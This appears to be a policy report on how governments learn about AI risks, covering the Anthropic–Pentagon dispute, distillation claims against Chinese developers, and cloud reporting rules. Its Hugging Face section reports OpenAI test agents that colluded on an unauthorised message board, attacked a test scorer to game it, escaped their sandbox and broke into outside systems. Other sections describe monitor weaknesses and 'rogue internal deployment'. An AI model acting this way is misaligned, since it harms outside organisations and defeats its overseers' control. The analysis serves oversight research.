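Palantir supplies software to the US military and has offered Claude as part of it since 2024. In early January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, citing a senior Defense Department official. At a regular check-in between the two companies, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive, who gathered that Anthropic disapproved. The executive was alarmed and reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

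Parts of the story were already public. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quoted an administration official who said Anthropic had asked whether the raid used its software, and that the question "caused real concerns". Two days later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who said the question "was raised in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", because people were shot during the raid. A Pentagon official told Fox News that the Palantir executive had passed the exchange on. In the Wall Street Journal's milder version, as summarised in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had used Claude.

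Several established outlets carried the story, but the alarming version came from government officials, and some of the unnamed officials may be the same person. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, later gave that version under his own name. On a podcast that Fortune (2026) covered in March, he recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". He took the matter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. But if Albergotti's account is right, Michael hadn't heard the conversation himself and was repeating what Palantir had told the Pentagon about it.

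Anthropic called Albergotti's account "false". Its spokesman said the company had not discussed the raid with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". This does not rule out that an employee asked about the raid in a technical meeting, and Fortune reports that Anthropic described the inquiry as routine. The dispute may be only about what the question meant, in which case the Pentagon's information depended on how one listener interpreted the questioner's tone.

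Palantir had its own reasons to be alarmed, including that its software could fail in front of one of its most important customers if Claude stopped working during an operation. Albergotti was told that language models usually make up only 10% to 20% of a Palantir application, so the company could probably replace Claude more easily than it could replace the Pentagon as a customer. Palantir also refuses on principle to control how the US government uses its technology. An executive who holds that view might hear disapproval in a question that a more neutral listener would think harmless. None of this suggests the executive made up the conversation.

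### From the remark to the designation

The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had demanded a contract that made Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. People briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the exchange with Palantir led to the break. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the two sides disagreed about what had set off the quarrel.

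On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or be named a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Herrera and Nolan note that the government had never applied the label to a US business. Hegseth also said he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on social media on 27 February, and Hegseth signed the formal designations under two different laws on 3 March.

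The best evidence of how much the Palantir exchange mattered is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The government's justification under the law at issue in that case was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. The memo described a risk that grew in stages as Anthropic insisted on its contract terms, supposedly claimed a right to approve operations, and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. In a later declaration, he said this referred to an executive's comment to one of the Pentagon's software vendors.

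The judge found very little evidence for that complaint. The government's record did not establish whether the executive had doubted that Claude could do the work, objected on moral or legal grounds, or meant something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use in question. Both sides agreed that, before the designation, Dario Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The judge wrote that the government had not explained its "inferential leap" from a question and some firm contract terms to a fear of sabotage.

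### Where the designation stands

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that the law covered sabotage by an "adversary", not an openly stated contract position. It permanently blocked that designation.

Anthropic lost its other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The result depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's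 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, which were based on a different law.

The second designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing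 Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

### A report about intentions

Officials can check Amazon's report of what a model did by running the model again, but they can't do the same with the impression Palantir reportedly passed on of what a developer might do. The people who know a company's intentions best work there, and they have a strong incentive to sound cooperative while a contract is at stake. Intentions also change, so even an accurate report might be out of date within two months.

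Much of Michael's fear could be restated as technical questions. He worried that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, and a Pentagon engineer could probably have determined in January whether that was possible. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Michael called such interference "reasonably likely" in his declaration of 17 March. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates.

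His other fear was that Claude might refuse an order. That depends on the model's behaviour, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test on realistic tasks before approving each new version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to such refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The refusals are better evidence than the Palantir exchange because someone could check them by sending the same requests again.

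No test could establish whether Anthropic would keep supplying new models to a customer whose operations it disliked. A partner's impression may be useful here, but mainly as a reason to ask Anthropic or line up a second supplier. It is a weak basis for a penalty. Such a penalty also raises a constitutional problem that a jailbreak report normally doesn't, because a company's opinion of a military operation may be protected speech. The California court found a First Amendment violation, while the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech argument against the other designation.

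### US developers on DeepSeek

OpenAI and Anthropic complained publicly and to officials about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but both companies' terms forbid customers from using the models' answers to build competing ones.

Microsoft noticed a possible case first. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for programmers in autumn 2024. Microsoft notified OpenAI.

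OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a memo on 12 February 2026 that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, partly by sending requests through other companies' services to hide where they came from. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' answers automatically. The committee had already concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to build its model.

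Anthropic published more detailed claims on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges claimed | What the requests were after | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Account details that led to particular researchers |
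| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and the use of software tools | Details that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Account and network details, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1%. How much these matter depends on how a developer uses them. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model. But a developer can use a small set of good examples at the end of training to teach a model a particular skill. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to improve the reasoning of much smaller models. The exchanges Anthropic reported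 are therefore too few to explain how DeepSeek built a whole model, though they could have helped with part of one.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained text generated by other companies' AI. That offers an innocent explanation for why DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which is often cited as evidence against the company. The reply doesn't cover the later conduct that Anthropic alleged.

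### What a rival's logs can establish

A developer's logs record what each account's user asked, when they asked it, and often how they paid. Thousands of accounts that send similar requests in a coordinated pattern are unlikely to belong to thousands of ordinary customers. If their users repeatedly ask Claude to write out its reasoning or grade answers against a scoring guide, somebody is probably collecting training material. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which is hard to explain as normal use.

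Identifying who sent the requests is harder. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese users often reach it through resellers, who may mix one developer's requests with those of unrelated customers. A developer's employees may also use a rival's model to write code or to compare it with their own. Anthropic's post did not include the logs or account records an outsider would need to rule out these explanations.

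The logs also can't show whether DeepSeek trained a model on the answers, which model it was, or how much the model improved. That evidence is in DeepSeek's training data and internal tests. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's published models, but a resemblance to Claude could come from training on web text. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have much better evidence that somebody collected their models' answers than that those answers explain a rival's success.

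OpenAI and Anthropic could both gain from the stronger conclusion. Chinese developers give away models that compete with products the two companies sell, and copying is an explanation for how those competitors caught up that flatters the two companies. Anthropic also argued in its post that the findings strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported.

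### How an official could check such a source

An official who receives a claim based on logs could ask for a sample of the requests and the method used to link the accounts to a named company. Government analysts could then test the method on accounts whose owners are known and count how often it identifies the wrong owner. They could also ask a cloud host or another developer whether the same network addresses and payment details appear in its records. Microsoft's detection is useful as such a check because Microsoft observed the traffic itself. The Stored Communications Act's exception for protecting a provider's own property may cover such disclosures.

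An official who is told about a conversation can at least ask for the exact words, any notes, and the name of the person who heard the conversation. Asking the same questions would have helped with the other companies that called officials about Fable 5 in June.

The official should also put the claim to the firm it concerns. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that, unless there is real urgency, the government must tell a US company about the unclassified evidence against it and let the company answer, at least in writing, before labelling it a security risk. The judge thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how Claude works. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process argument in the other case, so officials may not always have to do this. The Pentagon still had time to do it, because weeks passed between the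 exchange with Palantir and the designation. DeepSeek might ignore a request from Congress, but a detailed public accusation would at least give it specific claims to deny.

An official can record in a few lines what a source sells, whom it competes with, and what it wants the government to do. The record should also cover the interests of whoever receives the report. Michael wrote the risk assessment on Anthropic while he was negotiating the company's contract, although the Pentagon's own rules assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Outside experts could also review the evidence before the government acts. In June, they gave their opinions of Amazon's research only after the models were offline.

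## A victim and a testing company: Hugging Face and Irregular in 2026

When an AI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could describe the attack without anyone's permission because the evidence was on its own computers. It warned the public within days, though it did not know whose model had attacked it. A firm that tests models for developers may know much more about what those models can do, but it has usually promised to keep that knowledge confidential. Outside testers later learned a great deal about the same attack, and OpenAI had a say in how much they could publish.

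### Hugging Face's warning

The intrusion lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The following Thursday, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack and had reached some internal data and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and was still checking whether the attack had affected its partners or customers.

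Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, enough to reconstruct what the intruder did and when, but the company could not identify the model from them. The attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Hugging Face had wrongly suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

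Safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own computers. It reported the refusals to the commercial models' developers rather than to a government.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had also told "law enforcement agencies" about the intrusion, but it did not name them. One was probably the FBI. A Reuters article, carried by Republic World as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. By that account, the call took place no later than about 20 July, or by 16 July if the FBI was among the agencies in the announcement. The FBI declined to comment,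 and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.

After an earlier breach in 2024, Hugging Face also notified data protection authorities, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. The July announcement does not mention such authorities, possibly because the company had not yet determined whether the intruder had accessed anyone's personal data.

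When Hugging Face reported to the police that week, it did not know that an OpenAI model was able to do this, so it could not have told them. Officials who received the report could start looking for a criminal, but they had no reason to contact OpenAI.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The dates below come from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and Hugging Face's announcement. The "agents" are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision.

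| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | Announces nothing |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue | Announces nothing |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, take it offline and tell JFrog, the maker of the software, about a flaw | Announces nothing |
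| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | Announces nothing |
| 11–13 July | Does not notice the intrusion | Its systems are under attack |
| 16 July | Has not connected its tests with the attack | Announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Does not know whose model it was |
| 19 July | Receives a new alert about its test systems but sees no link to Hugging Face | Does not know whose model it was |
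| 20 July | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face | Confirms that the two companies' evidence matches |
| 21 July | Announces its agents' role | Works with OpenAI on the investigation |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of an attack by OpenAI's own agents. Three days later, the two companies compared evidence and connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. This was a clue to the attacker's identity, but it is unclear when anyone at Hugging Face noticed the name or understood what it meant.

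In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, which the team noticed on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and announced it. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after that announcement. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. The company's report in August gave the same order of events, and in it OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

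OpenAI first told a supplier, JFrog, giving it the details of the flaw on 6 July. This was sensible, since JFrog could repair it. By then, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken over the system and had revoked the agents' credentials. But according to the August report, it was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents that the agents had improvised a message board, or how significant their messages to each other were. Those leaders therefore could not have given a government a full warning.

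It is less clear whom OpenAI told after 20 July. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the policy research group IAPS urged Congress to ask whether OpenAI had rules on when to tell law enforcement or the government, and whether it had followed them. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no public authority. California's new law on advanced AI did not require a report, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The White House was monitoring the incident within days, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but the White House could have learned of the incident from the news.

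Other services were in a weaker position than Hugging Face. On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the same incident, and a few more in other tests. It said it was telling the owners itself. Some of them may not have known that anything had happened. In its August report, OpenAI identifies one only as "Organization 1", so an official who wanted that organization's version of events would have to ask OpenAI for the name.

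### What a researcher found from outside

OpenAI's account was still incomplete after its August report. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, two months before the break-in. Reuters reported his findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published in The Straits Times. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report does describe agents using someone else's Hugging Face credential that day, but the researchers who spoke to Reuters thought the probing went further than the report described. They found no evidence that the probing had succeeded.

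Two outside experts agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. One of them, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, called the activity a "clear warning sign". If either company had recognised it in May, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before July.

OpenAI then privately told Hugging Face what Wiedermann-Moeller, an outsider, had found. Until then, Hugging Face had not known about this part of the attack on its own site. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public.

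Hugging Face did not answer Reuters' questions about the May activity. By then the chipmaker Nvidia owned it. OpenAI had also given Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work and was contributing to Hugging Face's own study of the attack. A victim's freedom to speak helps the public only if the victim chooses to speak, and a company that depends on the developer's help has a reason to soften what it says. None of this is evidence that Hugging Face held anything back.

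### What METR and Redwood could publish

METR and Redwood Research saw evidence at OpenAI that Hugging Face had no way to see. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what its agents did, including the agents' written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also been testing, accounted for roughly 5%.

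A government would want this kind of information most, because it explains why the agents attacked and which model led them, which the victim could not determine from its logs.

OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could answer. They could study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation between 7 and 13 July, but not OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The dates excluded the probing in May and the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the investigators', who had not seen it beforehand. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the investigators' report at 91 pages, despite its narrow scope, and OpenAI's at 37.

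The agreement also allowed METR (2026) to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of some passages in response. In return, a statement at the top of the report had to disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe, so readers could learn that something important was missing but not what it was.

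Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed about how independent the investigation was. One complained that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and could refuse to invite the investigators next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and then let the investigators return twice for more data. The investigators took no payment, although METR estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to read the records.

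Relying on models to read the records was also a problem. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the OpenAI model that read the record did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught and reported the error, but they had too little time to read every record themselves.

The right to redact is the lesser worry, because the investigators disclosed it and still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Their dependence on the next invitation is harder to measure, because readers can see a redaction but not a sentence that an evaluator softened to stay welcome.

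### What evaluators usually promise

Most evaluation contracts include a non-disclosure agreement and give the developer the right to review the results before publication. The details vary, even between contracts with the same evaluator.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish, but METR said they "had no editorial control". METR also said in the report that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. These terms were better for readers than those of the Hugging Face investigation, because there OpenAI could comment on METR's tone.

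According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of the exercise, any of the four companies could have left at any point and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part. If that is right, it was a serious weakness, because a company that disliked its private report could have kept the public from learning that the report existed. The option to leave probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to join.

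In another arrangement, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and commented on the parts Anthropic had removed from the public version. An outsider who has read the missing passages can judge whether a company is hiding bad news or protecting its methods. Readers still have to trust the outsider, though that is easier than trusting the company.

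METR's rules for its staff are stricter than any of these agreements. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know which developer made it, and even among themselves they refer to it by an animal name, such as "playful-panda". Staff may use only public information when they comment on developers. They should also avoid confirming that they don't have access to a model, because a listener could then guess which models they do have access to.

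Suppose an official calls a METR researcher and asks whether any company has a model that could shut down a power grid. Under METR's rules, the researcher should not answer "no company is close", even if that is true, because staff may make such sweeping statements only in official communications. The official would have to ask METR formally, and METR would then have to consider what each developer had allowed it to disclose. METR's post includes only excerpts of the policy, and they contain no exception for warning a government about an urgent danger.

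Developers have good reasons to want such rules. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to models that were already public. It believes the intruders reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and developers would share less with it if they thought it was careless.

METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident on 30 September, according to METR's list of publications (2026). By then METR had a published report that it could quote without asking OpenAI again. A committee could subpoena anything OpenAI had removed, since confidentiality clauses usually let a witness obey a legal order. But the senators would first need to know that something had been removed, which is why METR's statements about redactions matter.

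METR wants such investigations to become routine. After the Hugging Face attack, it called on developers to keep systematic records of their agents' misbehaviour and examine the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR would like independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it.

### Irregular and the missing months

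Irregular, another company that tests AI models, has been involved in incidents with models from Meta and Google. The Google test took place in May 2026, and public confirmation came more than three months later, in September, after a press report. The dates alone do not show when Google learned what had happened, or whether anyone told the affected companies or a government in the meantime.

OpenAI also had one incident involving Irregular and another involving the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later described both as separate from the Hugging Face attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations during evaluations. Irregular's work for other developers is not evidence that it also ran Anthropic's evaluations.

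When a model gets out of a test that an outside company is running, the company is a witness and may also be partly to blame. It may have set up the test badly, or it may have followed the developer's instructions exactly. Either way, if it reports frankly, it could lose a client and be sued by whoever the model attacked. METR did not have this conflict of interest at OpenAI, because it arrived after the attack and had no part in causing it.

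The testing company's contract may also give it an excuse to stay silent. Non-disclosure agreements often cover the fact that a test took place, as well as its results. The company whose systems the model entered has signed no such agreement and can speak as freely as Hugging Face did, but only if it notices the intrusion. If it doesn't, only the tester and the developer know, and both have reasons to delay reporting it.

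A short clause in the tester's contract could fix much of this. It could require the tester to tell any outside company within a day or two if a model enters its systems, whatever else is confidential. The notice would not need to include how the model works or how it scored on the test. The victim mainly needs to know which of its systems to check, and it could then decide whether to call the police.

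### The Medicare portal

Australia's experience gives a rough idea of how long a warning can take when only the developer can give it. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August, and the government heard about it on 10 September.

Between 72 and 101 days passed from the access to the warning, depending on the day in June. OpenAI did not know for the first 32 to 91 of those days. It then had the information for at least ten days, and perhaps as many as 40, before the government did. Hugging Face announced its break-in three days after it ended.

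The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face saw an intruder on its own servers, whereas OpenAI had to search the records of an enormous number of tests for signs of activity on other people's servers. OpenAI may also have needed time to establish what its agents had done, since a vague warning to a health agency could cause needless alarm. But the agency could have helped establish this from its own logs, as Hugging Face did in a single day in July. A developer and an affected organization could investigate faster together than if the developer waited until it was certain before giving a warning.

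### Embedded evaluators and auditors

On 12 September, after a summer of such incidents, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. METR had already tried this at Anthropic in March, and in October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents for misbehaviour, and they too found previously unknown weaknesses.

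A third-party evaluator working inside OpenAI would probably have noticed the events of May and June sooner than anyone outside the company. OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' messages at the time, but an evaluator whose only job was to look for danger might have taken them more seriously. Whether the evaluator could have told a government would depend on their contract, not on where they worked.

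METR (2026) announced the March exercise at Anthropic that month and added detailed findings in May. Its tester had concluded that Anthropic's agents could sometimes set up a "rogue internal deployment", meaning that they could run inside the company without its control, if they had information about the monitoring that models usually find hard to guess. An official responsible for AI security would have wanted to know this in March. Anthropic had a good reason not to publish the finding before repairing the monitoring, but a confidential report to CAISI would not have helped an attacker.

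The contract terms that Charnock and colleagues discuss would permit such a report as a last resort. They are useful only if the evaluator can decide, without the developer's agreement, when that point has come.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September raises the same question about auditors. It provides for an external auditor, but because it is voluntary, it does not by itself release that auditor from a confidentiality clause. An auditor that found a dangerous weakness would need permission in its contract to tell the government, unless a law required the report. Some state laws are beginning to require outside audits, but an auditor hired only to satisfy the accord could not rely on them.

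In July, six members of the House from both parties proposed a bill that would go further than the accord, according to the article that Lieu's office republished. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them for independent security audits, and the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. The department could presumably withdraw accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to care about the government's opinion as well as the client's. Accreditation alone would not give the department the auditors' findings. The law would also have to state which findings auditors must send to the government and how quickly, and protect them from being sued by developers for doing so.

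## Requiring cloud providers to report large training runs: the US proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to tell it when a foreign customer used their computers to train a very large model. This was the most detailed US attempt to make an outsider report on AI development. Such a rule would not have let cloud companies choose whether to report, which official to tell or how long to wait, choices Amazon apparently had in June 2026. There is no sign that the rule ever took effect. It would not have covered Anthropic anyway, because Anthropic is an American company.

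### From rented servers to AI models

The proposal began as a measure against hackers, who can rent a server from one American company, use it to attack another, and abandon it before investigators find out who paid for it. *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), issued on the last full day of Trump's first term, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. The order covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing power, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It did not mention AI. Commerce proposed the rules three years later, although the order had set a deadline of 180 days.

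President Biden added AI in October 2023, when Section 4.2(c) of his Executive Order 14110 required Commerce to propose that cloud companies report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden presented the order as a further step under a national emergency declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. The emergency law behind both orders deals with threats from abroad, which probably explains why cloud companies would have reported only on foreign customers.

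Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, combined the two orders in one proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

### What hosts would have had to do

The proposed rule would have required every American company that rented out computing infrastructure to have a written programme for identifying its customers. Providers would have had to work out which customers were foreign and check who they were before opening an account, even for a free trial. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the details to collect from these customers: name, address, means of payment, email, telephone number and the IP addresses they connected from. A customer that was a company would also have had to name anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it. Trump's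 order had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce left them out as too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used, and to impose similar checks on foreign firms that resold their services.

A host had to report once it had "knowledge" of a deal that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model of the kind described in Biden's order. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in export law, so it also covered a host that was aware of a high probability of such a deal or deliberately avoided finding out.

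Commerce gave the example of an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will spend the credits on such a model. Amazon's investment in Anthropic is similarly circular, so it might have been an obvious case if Anthropic were foreign. In another example, a model looks too small to qualify at the outset, but changes during training give the host reason to think it will. The host must then report the deal, even though it had no duty to do so when it signed the contract.

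The report itself would have identified the customer and described the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- the training practices, including the type of chip
- how the customer protected the trained weights, and any serious breach of that protection in the past four years

None of this information describes what the model could do, although Commerce could have asked further questions about risks to national security. The host would also have had to certify that its report was true, correct and complete. It could have been confident about its own invoices, but it would mostly have had to rely on what the customer told it about past security breaches.

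Commerce asked the public whether hosts should also report "red flags", which it defined as patterns of activity that might indicate a cyberattack. Hosts would then have had to report what their customers did as well as how much computing they used.

A host had to report within 15 days of the deal or of learning that the deal qualified. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its American supplier, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal. Failing to report could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A person who broke the rule wilfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

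### How large is 10^26?

The proposal did not say how large a model had to be. Commerce intended to set the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. Biden's order had supplied a temporary definition, under which training had to take more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and happen in a single data centre whose linked computers could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second.

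Such an operation is usually called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip when Commerce wrote the proposal, can theoretically do about 10^15 of them a second at the precision normally used for training. In practice a chip spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, ten thousand chips would do 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26.

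| Number of chips | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 750 | About 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | About 290 days |
| 100,000 | About 29 days |
| 200,000 | About 14.5 days |

The run would take about 69 million chip-hours, regardless of the number of chips. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $139 million, and the largest civil penalty for not reporting it would be about $278 million. Newer chips do several times as much work, so a developer now needs fewer of them.

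The two thresholds in the temporary definition were poorly matched. Ten thousand H100s have a theoretical speed of about 10^19 operations a second, a tenth of what the definition required. A developer could therefore run 10,000 of these chips for ten months and exceed 10^26 operations without anyone having to report it.

Reports could also arrive too late. If the contract makes the plan clear, the 15 days start when the customer signs, and Commerce may hear about the run before it begins. But if a host realises only in the third week that its customer is using 100,000 chips for a large training run, the run could be over before the report is due. With 200,000 chips, a whole run would fit inside the 15 days. A report that came through a foreign reseller could take 30 days, slightly longer than the run on 100,000 chips.

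### What a host can measure

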